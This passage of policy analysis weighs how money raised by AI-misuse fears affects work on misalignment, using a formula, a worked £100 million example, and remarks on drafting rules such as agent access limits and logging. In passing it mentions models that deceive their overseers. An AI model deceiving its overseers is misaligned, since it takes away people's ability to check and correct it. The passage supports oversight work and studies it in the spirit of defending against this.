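The overall effect depends on how much money concern about misuse brings in, how much of it also helps against misalignment, and what misalignment work loses. Roughly,

net gain for misalignment = s × G − L

where G is the extra money, s is the share of it that also protects against misaligned models, and L is the loss to existing misalignment work.

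Suppose a hacking scare brings a testing institute £100 million, but the institute moves alignment researchers with a £6 million budget to cyber work. If the institute spends 30% of the new money on weight security, permissions for agents and activity logs, misalignment policy gains a net £24 million. If it spends all the new money on better request filters, misalignment policy loses £6 million. If a different agency gets the money for filters and the alignment researchers stay where they are, funding for misalignment policy doesn't change.

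The formula oversimplifies by treating all spending as interchangeable. Spending £30 million on locks can't replace the only team that tests whether models deceive their overseers. Moving a small specialist team could therefore do more harm than good even when the formula gives a positive total. Such a move is most likely in institutes where the same few people handle both risks. A separate budget for propensity tests would prevent it while letting the misuse and misalignment teams share computers, access to models and security staff.

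Whether a misuse rule also helps with misalignment depends partly on its wording. A duty to limit what an AI agent can access guards against harm whether or not anyone asked for it. Drafters can sometimes extend a misuse rule to cover misalignment with little extra effort. For example, a law that makes companies log which employees use an unfiltered model could also make them log what the model does.
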